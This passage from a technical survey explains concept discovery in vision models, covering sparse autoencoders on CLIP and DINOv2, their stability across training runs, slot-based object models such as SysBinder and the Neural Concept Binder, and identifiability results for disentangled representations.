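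Stricter sparsity gave higher scores but worse reconstructions. A Matryoshka SAE captured 31% of the variance with one active unit per image, 67% with 20, and 75% with 50. Pach and colleagues chose 20 active units.

The highest-scoring unit tended to improve as the dictionary grew, reaching a score of 1.00 at an expansion factor of 64. The typical unit improved only up to a factor of 4 and then got worse, although the number of high-scoring units kept growing. A perfect top score is less impressive than it sounds, since a unit that responds to just two near-identical pictures could get one.

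A small dictionary is more practical when someone has to inspect or label every unit. De Santis and colleagues keep the expansion factor at 4 or below so that annotation remains manageable. Klotz and colleagues also recommend moderate sizes, after comparing units with human annotations. Dictionaries at the other extreme have 32,000 units and are better suited to exploration than to a classifier in which someone has to check every input.

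### Dead units

Some units, called dead units, are never active on any training image. With TopK, for example, a unit that never ranks in the top k receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so training on that error alone does not reactivate it. The usual remedy is to add a second reconstruction term to the loss, with a weight of 1/32. This term trains the dead units, typically the 512 with the highest values, to reconstruct the error left by the active units.

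Other units are active so rarely that they hardly matter. De Santis and colleagues remove both kinds after training. They count the pictures on which each unit is active and delete the units below a cutoff. To set the cutoff, they feed the rebuilt activations into the classifier and compute

$$1 - \frac{L(\hat a) - L(a)}{L(0) - L(a)} ,$$

where L is the classifier's loss with rebuilt, original or all-zero activations. If these losses are 1.3, 1 and 7, the SAE preserves 95% of what the classifier gains from the activations. The cutoff may lower this figure by about one percentage point. The test protects the classifier's accuracy, which isn't the same as protecting every useful concept. A unit for a rare bird could fall below the cutoff because so few pictures show that bird.

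### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Training the same SAE twice on the same data with different random seeds can produce very different dictionaries. Names and corrections from one run then don't carry over to the next. A given unit may also reflect an accident of SAE training rather than the image model.

Since the units have no fixed order, a comparison must first pair them up. Fel, Lubana and colleagues use the pairing π that makes the average cosine similarity as high as possible:

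$$\text{Stability} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\big(D_i, D'_{\pi(i)}\big) .$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest average cosine without trying every possible pairing. Suppose the first unit of one run has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two units of another run, and the second unit has cosines of 0.85 and 0.1 with the same two. Pairing the closest two units first leaves the other pair with a cosine of 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The alternative pairing has cosines of 0.8 and 0.85, for an average of about 0.83.

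Across four runs on DINOv2, TopK SAEs had a stability, or average cosine between matched directions, of about 0.5. In one case, the closest match in another run to the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a cosine of 0.58. An average of 0.5 could mean that half of the concepts return and unrelated ones replace the rest, which is roughly how Fel, Lubana and colleagues interpret it, or that every direction has turned by 60 degrees. Distinguishing these cases requires the cosines of individual pairs. Choi and colleagues compared individual units across runs of a ReLU SAE with 12,288 units on CLIP and found that about 4,000 had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7 in the other runs.

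### Archetypal SAEs

An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere, including where there are no activations. Archetypal SAEs prevent this with the constraint of archetypal analysis, that each direction is a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so Fel, Lubana and colleagues first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres with K-means. The dictionary is then

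$$D = WC + \Lambda .$$

C holds the cluster centres, and W here holds the averaging weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1 for each direction. If the only centres were (4, 0) and (0, 2), weights of 3/4 and 1/4 would give (3, 0.5), and no choice of weights could give (−1, 1). The strict version leaves out Λ, which the relaxed version uses to let each direction move a small distance away from its average.

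On DINOv2, Fel, Lubana and colleagues got these results with 2,000 concepts:

| Method | Variance captured | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 84% | 0.71 | 87 |
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.54 | 142 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 90% | 0.54 | 128 |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 55% | 0.93 | 7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.93 | 6 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE is nearly as accurate as TopK and far more stable. Stable rank, in the last column, is roughly the number of dimensions over which the directions spread out. Fel, Lubana and colleagues count a low value as a sign of structure, but directions that lie in only a few dimensions are similar to one another anyway, so two runs could get a high stability score without finding the same concepts.

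This problem affects two further tests less because they compare the directions with something known. One finds the dictionary direction closest to a classifier's weight vector for each class. With 32,000 directions on ResNet50, the average cosine was 0.31 for TopK and 0.62 for the loosest archetypal version. The same version did worse than TopK on another network, ConvNeXt, when the dictionary had only 512 directions.

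The other test uses collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. Each dictionary has as many units as the set has objects, and is scored by how accurately the best single unit predicts whether an object is present. On DINOv2, TopK reached 81%, K-means 77% and the strict archetypal version 95%. If all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" is right in 56% to 80% of cases, depending on the set, so TopK's result is modest. The archetypal result shows that units can match objects closely in simple pictures.

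### ConSDL

Choi and colleagues trace part of the instability to the encoder gap. Each training step updates the directions using the encoder's codes, so errors in the codes may push different runs towards different dictionaries. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. It repeats three steps:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find the code for each activation that minimises half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the amounts. An iterative algorithm called FISTA does this.
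2. Keep the units that have non-zero amounts, and recompute those amounts without the penalty.
3. Hold the codes fixed and adjust the dictionary to reduce the error. An extra penalty pushes apart directions that are active together and point almost the same way.

For the activation (3, 1) and the three directions used earlier, with λ at 0.1, the first step selects the first and third directions with amounts of about 2.19 and 1.19. The second step corrects these to 2.25 and 1.25, which rebuild (3, 1) exactly. The first two directions could also rebuild it exactly, with amounts of 3 and 1, but the first step doesn't select this pair because its amounts sum to 4 instead of 3.5, which makes the penalty larger.

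For the synthetic tests, Choi and colleagues generated 768-dimensional activations in 16 settings, using 3,072 to 12,288 random directions with about 60 active at a time. In some settings all directions were equally common, and in others a few were far more common than the rest. They compared ConSDL with six SAEs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, iSAE and MP-SAE, which picks units one at a time, each to explain what is left over. ConSDL recovered the true directions and codes almost perfectly in every setting. The others got worse as the dictionary grew and the frequencies became more unequal. With equal frequencies, TopK's average cosine similarity with the true directions fell from 0.98 at the smallest dictionary size to 0.18 at the largest. These activations are sums of a few directions by construction, as ConSDL assumes, so the results show how well it works when that assumption holds.

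The same tests support using consistency between runs as a stand-in for correctness, although two runs can agree on the wrong directions. Methods whose runs agreed with one another also tended to recover the ground truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes.

Nobody knows the true dictionary for a real model, so Choi and colleagues measured agreement between training runs with three different seeds. They used CLIP, DINOv2 and two small language models, each with three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. They compared dictionaries by cosine similarity and codes by the correlation between the activations of paired units. ConSDL averaged 0.84 for dictionaries and 0.78 for codes, which is 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six SAEs it was compared with. Its gains over the best SAE on each measure were 1.9% and 13.3%. MP-SAE finds almost equally consistent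 directions, so ConSDL mainly improves the consistency of the codes. The six SAEs do not include an archetypal SAE, so it is unclear how the two remedies compare.

A dictionary can score high on stability and still contain many duplicate directions. With 12,288 units on CLIP, ConSDL without the extra penalty in step 3 scored 0.85 for dictionary stability but had 5,564 duplicates, while the full method scored 0.78 and had one. Anyone who reports stability should therefore also report the number of duplicates.

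A consistent dictionary is useful only if its units carry recognisable information. Choi and colleagues tested whether they do by predicting classes in six image datasets from either the single most informative unit or the five most informative. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | CLIP, 1 unit | CLIP, 5 units | DINOv2, 1 unit | DINOv2, 5 units |
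|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| MP-SAE | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

ConSDL was the best of the seven methods with one unit on CLIP and the second worst with five units on DINOv2. Choi and colleagues call the differences marginal, which is fair for most columns but understates the differences in the last one. Consistency alone evidently doesn't make units more informative about classes.

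ConSDL also tends to divide concepts more finely. A ReLU SAE had one unit for "beer bottle", where ConSDL had five related units for things like bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. When the ConSDL dictionary grew fourfold, one "Golden Retriever" unit split into six, for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. This helps a researcher who wants detail, but someone who needs a single "beer bottle" concept must combine several units. ConSDL also takes more compute to train than an ordinary SAE, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models.

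### What SAEs have found in CLIP

Pach and colleagues compared SAE units with CLIP's own neurons. The best neuron had a monosemanticity score of 0.01. In SAEs with no more units than there were neurons, the best unit scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. Sparsity explains part of this difference. A neuron has some value for every picture, so its score averages over nearly all pairs, and 0.01 is about the average similarity between DINOv2 vectors of different pictures. A unit that is zero for most pictures averages over far fewer pairs. But participants in the user study found high-scoring units more focused, so the score isn't only an effect of sparsity.

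They also tested how changing the activations of individual units affected behaviour. LLaVA is a language model that receives images through CLIP. They inserted an SAE between CLIP and LLaVA, gave LLaVA a blank white image, and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the activation of the "pencil" unit, the poem's subject changed from love to pencils. Lowering the activations of the "knife" and "laptop" units made LLaVA leave those objects out of its descriptions.

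In a broader test, the researchers raised 1,000 units one at a time and asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word. The similarity between that word and the unit's top pictures averaged 0.26 with the unit raised and 0.21 without. For comparison, matching pictures and class names scored 0.28, and random pairs scored 0.19. This test shows that the directions affect what a later model does, which a successful probe does not show.

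### What SAEs have found in DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 units on DINOv2, allowing eight active units per vector. To see which concepts a task uses, they multiplied each concept's average amount by its weight in a linear classifier trained for that task on DINOv2 activations.

Classification used the widest range of concepts. The 50 most important concepts for outlining objects all followed edges and contours. DINOv2 received no distance measurements in training, but its 50 most important concepts for estimating distance fell mainly into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows, and changes between sharp and smooth texture.

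Some of the important concepts for classes such as "rabbit" were active everywhere except on the animal. Fel, Wang and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They depend on the animal, since they disappear when it is removed from the picture. A heat map of such a concept could mislead someone into thinking that the classifier relies on grass.

Other units had little to do with objects. Three were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Hundreds were active only on registers, which are extra vectors that, like the class token, don't correspond to any patch. These units responded to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting and artistic style. Researchers who discard the registers lose these concepts.

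Several findings fit poorly with the idea of sparse, nearly perpendicular directions. The position units are always active, many directions cluster together, and some pairs are almost exactly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts. A program that treats a cosine near −1 as "unrelated" would wrongly separate two directions that belong to one scale. Fel, Wang and colleagues propose that a patch vector is a sum of several mixtures, for instance one that places it near "rabbit" among animals and another near "brown" among colours. A concept would then be a region around a typical example instead of a direction. However, some of the clustering may come from the archetypal constraint, since Fel, Lubana and colleagues found that it concentrates directions in far fewer dimensions than TopK does.

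### Do the concepts form hierarchies?

A hierarchy would make thousands of units easier to handle. A program could infer "bird" from "rooster", and a person could change a whole family of concepts at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a useful hierarchy requires. The parent should be more general than its children, and the children should resemble one another. When a child is active, its parent should be active too, usually at least as strongly, and their activations should rise together. At least one child should also often be active when the parent is.

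They tested six types of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4's image encoder. For most of the SAE types, they built the hierarchy from 500,000 images by linking two units if the general one was usually active whenever the specific one was. They then measured the hierarchy's quality on another 500,000 images.

An ordinary TopK SAE on CLIP already contained a partial hierarchy. About a third of its units belonged to it, and the parents were mostly more general than their children. But even when a parent and child were both active, the parent was often weakly active when the child was strongly active. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, as opposed to the familiar kind, in which the parent is inactive. A program that detects birds by applying a threshold to the "bird" unit could therefore miss images that strongly activate the "rooster" unit.

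Nested training helped only partly. Matryoshka SAEs with nested dictionary sizes learned mostly broad concepts and few levels. A variant that nests sparsity levels, by reconstructing each activation with several different numbers of active units, placed 1,147 units at the third level or deeper, compared with 80 for TopK. Soft absorption remained a problem for both. H-SAE builds parents and children into the network, but the children were often no more specific than their parents or had no clear meaning.

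These measurements involve no human judgement. They use the monosemanticity score to decide which of two concepts is more general, and the method for building the hierarchy favours pairs that already meet one of the requirements. Grandien and colleagues therefore also inspected examples. In one, "birds" included chickens, which divided further into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also included angels, probably because of their wings. In another, swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables shared the parent "pool". CLIP was trained on captions, which use the same word for all three, and a program that treated this parent as a body of water would make errors about billiard tables.

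## Finding objects and their attributes with slot-based models

An SAE code for a whole image can be the same for a red cube beside a blue sphere as for a blue cube beside a red sphere. A separate direction for each combination of attributes would remove the ambiguity but require many more directions. CLEVR objects have three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials, so 15 directions would become 96. The code also wouldn't show that a large red cube and a small red cube share a colour and a shape. Patch vectors preserve location, but a cube may cover a dozen patches, and their codes don't record that the patches belong to one object.

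Slot-based models give each object its own vector, called a slot. Some also divide each slot into blocks, each meant to hold one attribute. Clustering, factorisation and SAEs analyse an existing image model, whereas slot-based methods train a new encoder. Their concepts are useful for describing pictures to a program, but they don't explain how an existing model such as CLIP works.

### Slot attention

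*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard way to obtain slots. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each of which includes its position in the grid. The model draws several slots at random from one learned distribution, then refines them three times.

1. Compute a score $m_{ij}$ for how well the feature vector at position i matches slot j.
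2. Convert the scores at each position into shares that add up to 1 across the slots:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{m_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{m_{il}}} .$$

3. For each slot, average the feature vectors, weighted by the slot's shares, and update the slot with this average through a small recurrent network.

The shares make the slots compete, because a position that goes mostly to one slot has little left for the others. Suppose there are two slots and three positions, two on a cube and one on a sphere. Slot 1 has scores of 2, 2 and 0, and slot 2 has scores of 0, 0 and 2. Slot 1 then gets shares of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.12, so its average is 94% cube and 6% sphere, while slot 2's average is 79% sphere. If the weights only had to add up to 1 across positions, as in ordinary attention, both slots could put their weight on the cube and leave out the sphere. The procedure resembles a soft version of K-means, with a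 learned measure of similarity and a learned update.

During training, a decoder turns each slot separately into an image and a mask. The masks determine how much each image contributes at each pixel, and training reduces the difference between the combined image and the original. The loss has no term for objects. Slots probably come to represent them because each slot has limited capacity, and the pixels of one object are easier to describe together than pixels from several.

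On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, the model grouped pixels almost exactly by object, with an adjusted Rand index (agreement between two groupings, corrected for chance) of 98.8%. On flat coloured shapes, the index was 91.3%. These scores ignore background pixels, so they don't penalise a slot that also covers a wide border around its object.

All slots share the same weights, so any slot can hold any object, and users can change the number of slots after training. The order of the slots is arbitrary, so a sphere may be in slot 2 for one picture and slot 5 for the next. A program that uses the slots therefore has to treat them as an unordered set.

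### Dividing a slot into blocks

A slot keeps the attributes of one object together, but colour, shape and size are mixed across all its numbers. *Neural Systematic Binder* (Singh, Kim and Ahn, 2022) introduced SysBinder to separate them. SysBinder divides each slot into M blocks of d numbers. It computes each slot's average as before, then cuts that average into M equal segments. Segment m updates only block m, through a network used only for that block.

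After each update, SysBinder replaces the block with a mixture of learned prototype vectors. If the rows of $C_m$ are the prototypes for block m, the new value of the block s is

$$s \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s\,C_m^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) C_m ,$$

where softmax turns the similarities between the block and the prototypes into weights that add up to 1. This restricts what a block can hold and encourages it to specialise. When the researchers removed the prototypes, the slots still separated the objects and still contained their attributes, but the blocks were much less specialised. The decoder matters too. SysBinder's decoder is a transformer that uses all the blocks together, and the blocks also became less specialised when the researchers replaced it with one that draws each slot separately.

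The training data doesn't specify which block should hold colour, so Singh and colleagues worked out what each block represented afterwards by clustering its values and looking at the objects in each cluster. On CLEVR-Easy, where only colour, shape and position vary, different blocks represented each of the three. Swapping the colour blocks of two objects and decoding the result produced an image with their colours swapped.

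To measure specialisation, researchers train classifiers to predict each attribute from a slot and record how important each block is for each prediction. They then compute three scores:

- **Disentanglement** is high if each block matters for only one attribute. For a single block it is 1 minus the entropy of its importances, with the number of attributes as the base of the logarithm. With four attributes, a block that matters only for colour scores 1, and a block that matters equally for colour and shape scores 0.5.
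- **Completeness** is high if each attribute depends on only one block.
- **Informativeness** is the accuracy of the predictions.

SysBinder scored nearly twice as high as earlier slot models for disentanglement and completeness on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, the second of which also varies size and material and has 137 colours. It also worked on CLEVR-Tex, where objects and backgrounds have any of 57 textured materials. It needs more blocks than there are attributes. On CLEVR-Easy, which has three attributes, it did badly with four blocks and much better with eight.

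Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) argue in *LinSlot* that cutting every slot into equal segments, an arbitrary choice, limits the quality of the blocks. They start from ordinary slots and assume that each slot is approximately a sum of contributions from its object's attributes. To test this, they made pairs of pictures in which one object differs in one attribute, such as red in one and blue in the other. Subtracting the object's two slots gives a "red to blue" direction, which should be the same for a different object if the assumption holds. For slot attention on CLEVR-Easy, the cosine between two such estimates was 0.66, compared with 0.22 for changes in different attributes. This supports the assumption only roughly, since a cosine of 0.66 is an angle of about 49 degrees.

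LinSlot first trains the slots, then projects each one onto a set of learned directions. The blocks compete for these projections, much as slots compete for positions in the image. LinSlot had better disentanglement and completeness than SysBinder on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, and roughly matched the best method on CLEVR-Tex. Its results also varied less between training runs.

Gandhi and colleagues prove that the correct blocks are recoverable up to their order and a shift, but they take the slots as given and assume that objects are built in this additive way. In one of their experiments, LinSlot reached a disentanglement of 0.97 and a completeness of 0.73. These scores mean that each block mostly encodes one attribute, but the same attribute may be spread over several blocks.

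### The Neural Concept Binder

SysBinder's blocks contain continuous numbers, and a program that needs to know whether an object is red still has to decide which values count as red. The framework in *Neural Concept Binder* adds a step that converts each block into a symbol. Training takes four steps:

1. Train SysBinder to reconstruct unlabelled pictures. This took about 108 GPU hours.
2. Encode pictures that contain one object each, and keep the slot with the highest attention value, since the other slots may hold background. In a check on 2,000 pictures, this gave the same slot as the true object outlines 99.45% of the time.
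3. Cluster the encodings of each block separately with HDBSCAN, the algorithm that Vielhaben and colleagues used to find curved regions. A search over its settings keeps those with the best score for how dense and well separated the clusters are.
4. Give each cluster a symbol, such as A3 for cluster 3 of block A. Store the symbol with the cluster's average encoding, called a prototype, and with some representative members, called exemplars.

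To encode a new object, the Binder compares each block with the stored entries for that block and takes the symbol of the nearest one. If the entries are the pairs $(e_l, v_l)$ of an encoding and a symbol, the symbol for a block encoding z is

$$c = v_{l^*}, \qquad l^* = \arg\min_l \lVert e_l - z \rVert .$$

Suppose that block A has two numbers and these four stored entries, and that a new object has the encoding (3.2, 1.5).

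| Stored entry | Encoding | Symbol | Distance to (3.2, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| prototype | (1, 1) | A1 | 2.26 |
| exemplar | (3, 1) | A1 | 0.54 |
| prototype | (5, 2) | A2 | 1.87 |
| exemplar | (5, 3) | A2 | 2.34 |

The nearest entry is the exemplar at (3, 1), so the block gets the symbol A1. With prototypes alone, it would get A2. Exemplars help here because the first cluster is stretched out and its average lies far from some of its members. If the same procedure gives B2 for the object's other block, the object is encoded as (A1, B2). Someone still has to look at examples to find out that A1 means, say, blue.

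The rule always returns a symbol, however far away the nearest entry is. An encoding of (40, 40), unlike anything in training, would become A2 without warning. When using the Binder on new kinds of pictures, it therefore helps to keep the distance along with the symbol. The Binder can also take a vote among several nearest entries, which gives a rough probability for the symbol, but this did not improve accuracy.

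### Continuous and discrete encodings

SysBinder describes an object with 2,048 numbers, and the Binder reduces these to at most 16 symbols, one per block. To measure the loss, *Neural Concept Binder* trains decision trees to predict the attributes of objects from their encodings. With 2,000 labelled encodings for training, the average accuracy was:

| Encoding | CLEVR-Easy | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
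| SysBinder, continuous | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Neural Concept Binder | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| SysBinder, one prototype chosen per block after training | 92.5% | 86.2% |
| SysBinder, made discrete gradually during training | 95.8% | 88.9% |
| SysBinder, discrete from the start of training | 22.9% | 36.5% |

Clustering SysBinder's encodings after training lowers performance by less than two percentage points. Making the model discrete during training works less well, and making it discrete from the start seems to prevent it from learning at all. SysBinder's own prototypes work poorly in place of clusters, perhaps because they are mixed together during training, so a single prototype needn't correspond to one colour or shape.

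The loss is also small because of the attributes tested. CLEVR has a fixed list of colours, shapes, sizes and materials, so a good set of clusters can preserve nearly everything the test covers. Symbols lose differences within a cluster, such as slightly different shades of red, and they don't record that orange is closer to red than to blue. The test leaves out position, which has no natural clusters. Most blocks had at most 20 symbols on CLEVR-Easy and 50 on CLEVR, but a few had far more, and some of these encoded position.

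People can list the symbols, look at the stored examples for each, and merge or delete entries. A program such as a Sudoku solver can use the symbols directly. Symbols also allow less leakage than continuous values, and a classifier can learn their meanings from fewer labelled examples.

However, the symbols still have to be matched to human concepts. In one trained model, four different blocks had a symbol for grey, and one of those symbols also covered red. HDBSCAN may also split one colour into several clusters within a block.

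The quality of the symbols depends on the encodings they are derived from. If two objects end up in one slot, the Binder has only one set of symbols for both, and clustering cannot separate them. Training SysBinder for 50 epochs instead of several hundred does less harm, lowering accuracy on CLEVR from 97.3% to 95.2%. All these tests use computer-generated CLEVR scenes with simple shapes on a plain background, so they provide little evidence of how often slots would fail on photographs.

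### Slots on natural images

Most slot models for photographs no longer reconstruct pixels. *QASA* (2026) credits this change to DINOSAUR, which trains the slots to reconstruct the features of a pretrained encoder, such as DINO. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that slot attention methods still depend too much on low-level features, and that their encoder has to stay fixed because training needs a stable target.

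The most direct test of whether such slots are useful comes from Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*. They connected slot models to a language model, in the same way that LLaVA uses CLIP, and asked it questions about pictures. Each slot model supplied seven slots, and DINOv2 supplied 196 patch vectors. For comparison, they also replaced the image vectors with random noise. The percentages of correct answers with Phi-2, a small language model, were:

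| Image vectors | GQA | OOD-CV | SugarCrepe | NaturalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 38.2 | 51.0 | 49.4 | 0.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, 7 slots | 52.2 | 55.2 | 70.9 | 2.9 |
| DINOSAURv2, 7 slots | 53.2 | 53.9 | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| mFRESA, 7 slots | 53.9 | 55.6 | 77.3 | 4.2 |
| DINOv2, 196 patch vectors | 57.8 | 58.0 | 82.1 | 8.4 |

GQA contains general questions about photographs, and OOD-CV uses pictures with unusual textures and backgrounds. NaturalBench pairs similar questions and pictures so that nobody can answer from the text alone. mFRESA, the researchers' own model, reconstructs pixels, DINOv2 features and a description of edges together.

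SugarCrepe is the test closest to the problem of the red cube and the blue sphere. The model must choose between a true caption and a false one, which may swap the attributes of two objects. Slots should help most here, yet DINOv2 scores nearly five points higher than the best slot model. DINOv2 has the advantage of supplying 28 times as many vectors, so the slots preserve a lot of information for their size. But there is no sign yet that they are better at keeping attributes with the right objects in photographs. A larger language model raised scores on most of these tests, but DINOv2 still beat every slot model on all four.

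Finding objects in photographs is also much harder than in CLEVR. Singh and colleagues compared four models on COCO, and the average overlap between predicted and true outlines (the shared area divided by the combined area) was between 25% and 35%. FT-DINOSAUR had the best outlines but the lowest accuracy of the four on a general question-answering test. Unlike the others, it adjusts the DINOv2 encoder during training, which removes one of the weaknesses that Tian and colleagues describe. Singh and colleagues suspect that adjusting the encoder on a fairly small dataset made its features less general. This shows that good outlines don't guarantee useful slots, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

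They also checked whether correct answers depended on the right slots. One score multiplies each correct answer by the overlap between the predicted outlines and the objects in question, and mFRESA reached 39% on it. A stricter version counts only the slots that influenced the answer most, and mFRESA's score fell to 14%. Information about an object may therefore be spread over several slots, although the method for finding the influential slots may be at fault. If the information is spread out, a program that reads an object's attributes from the slot covering it could miss some of them. The pictures were easier than many photographs, because the researchers excluded any with more than seven marked objects.

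Researchers have made less progress on attribute blocks than on slots. As of October 2026, Gandhi and colleagues had tested their blocks only on variants of CLEVR. They also checked whether slots are additive on MOVi-C, a set of more complex rendered scenes, and found that the cosine between two estimates of the same attribute change was only 0.22, compared with 0.10 for different changes. They attribute this to slots that split an object or merge several. Whatever the cause, a method that relies on additive slots has little additive structure to use on these scenes.

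Other approaches have similar gaps. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) separates objects and attributes without slot attention, but it tests the two together on CLEVR scenes in four artistic styles, where the attribute it separates is the style of the whole picture. *Learning Global Object-Centric Representations via Disentangled Slot Attention* (2024) builds on DINO features and separates an object's identity from its extrinsic attributes, a coarser division than colour, shape and material.

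Pretrained features may themselves make some attributes harder to discover. *Oh-A-DINO* (2025) tested how well different encodings retrieve objects with given attributes on CLEVR and CLEVRTex. DINO features were better than slots for shape and size, but adding a separately learned encoding helped especially with colour and material. If DINO features represent colour and material weakly, a slot model trained to reconstruct those features could lose both attributes before any block can encode them.

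## Why discovered concepts do not match human concepts by default

A Neural Concept Binder can use one symbol for both grey and red, and an SAE can learn a different dictionary from each random seed. Better training removes some of these faults, but others would remain even with perfect training, because the activations alone often don't determine which concepts are right.

### Many dictionaries fit the same activations

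Suppose that codes Z and a dictionary D rebuild a table of activations. For any invertible matrix R,

$$ZD = (ZR^{-1})(RD) ,$$

so the dictionary RD rebuilds the table with exactly the same error, although each of its directions may mix several of the old ones. Discovery methods therefore add constraints such as sparsity. These narrow the choice, but they don't necessarily lead to the concepts people use.

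In a hypothetical layer with two neurons, the first measures sand and the second measures sea. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent the human concepts of sand and sea, while (2, 1) and (1, 2) each mix the two.

| Activation | Amounts of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Amounts of (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
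| Non-zero amounts | 6 | 4 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all three activations exactly, but the mixed one is sparser. The L1 penalty also favors the mixed dictionary. With every direction scaled to length 1, the amounts add up to 8 for sand and sea and to about 6 for the mixtures. An SAE trained on these photographs would therefore learn "beach with a lot of sand" and "beach with a lot of sea". With room for a third direction, it could represent the photographs even more sparsely by giving each one its own direction.

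This happens because sand and sea always occur together. Representing a photograph of a desert, with activation (1, 0), would require 2/3 of the first mixture and −1/3 of the second, but ordinary SAEs don't allow negative amounts. A single desert photograph would therefore rule out an exact fit with the mixed pair, but no number of beach photographs with similar proportions of sand and sea would do so.

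Even a fixed dictionary can leave the codes undetermined. In the ConSDL example, the activation (3, 1) had two exact codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, every sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different units on some inputs. Two runs could therefore produce identical dictionaries but assign different concepts to the same image.

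Nelson and colleagues also give four conditions under which separate runs should nearly agree, up to the order and sign of the units:

- The SAE rebuilds the activations accurately.
- The training data covers the activations densely.
- Directions that are active together are distinct enough. If two of them almost coincide, the SAE can shift an amount from one to the other with hardly any effect on the reconstruction.
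- Concepts occur in varied combinations. In particular, each concept must sometimes be the only one that two pictures share, which never happens for sand if every picture with sand also has sea.

The conditions concern agreement between runs, which Nelson and colleagues treat only as a prerequisite for finding the true concepts.

### The impossibility result

The best-known negative result concerns disentangled representations, in which each number encodes one factor that varies between images, such as size or brightness. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that no unsupervised method can guarantee such a representation without further assumptions about both the model and the data. Their theorem applies to two or more statistically independent factors, however those factors produce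 an image.

The proof constructs a second set of factors, each of which depends on all the original ones, that generates exactly the same distribution of images. Suppose that size s and brightness b are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Then

$$u = \frac{s+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{s-b}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent and also follow a standard normal distribution. A process that starts from u and v, converts them back to s and b, and draws the picture produces the same images as one that starts from s and b. A method that sees only the images can't tell which process made them. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes, even infinite data wouldn't help. Nothing is statistically wrong with u and v, but people talk about size and brightness.

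The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating images, but real images have a particular structure. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) therefore leaves open that a method could succeed in practice if its built-in assumptions fit that structure. In the paper's experiments, however, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models and found no apparent way to pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels, so a user may not be able to tell when a training run has found the right factors.

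Concept discovery in a trained model is easier in one respect, because the encoder is fixed and most methods search only for straight directions. These constraints exclude many of the alternatives in the theorem, but not u and v, which are a rotation of s and b.

### When discovery does recover the true concepts

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, ask which extra assumptions are enough. They suppose that K true concepts, with amounts z, generate each image and that the encoder's activation is a linear function of them, e = Dz, where the K × K matrix D is invertible. (They multiply from the left, so here the columns of D are the concept directions.) A discovery method outputs a matrix M. It succeeds if the entries of Me are the entries of z, apart from their order and scale. Four methods come with a guarantee:

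| Method | Requirement on the concepts | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | uncorrelated, with unequal variances | their directions are perpendicular |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | independent, at most one normally distributed | none |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | none | each concept affects different pixels |
| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | none | effects on the pixels are perpendicular, and their relative sizes vary between images |

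ICA looks for directions whose amounts are statistically independent. Its requirements rule out size and brightness in the example above, because both are normally distributed. They also rule out most concepts in photographs, because these tend to occur together, as wing colour does with head colour and sand does with sea.

DMA and IMA, which Leemann and colleagues introduce, avoid this problem by using the pixels. DMA computes how strongly each number in the activation responds to each pixel. This gives every candidate direction a map of the pixels that affect it, and DMA adjusts the directions until these maps overlap as little as possible. Beak length and wingspan may be strongly correlated across birds, but they affect different pixels. Both methods assume that the encoder ignores changes that don't come from the concepts.

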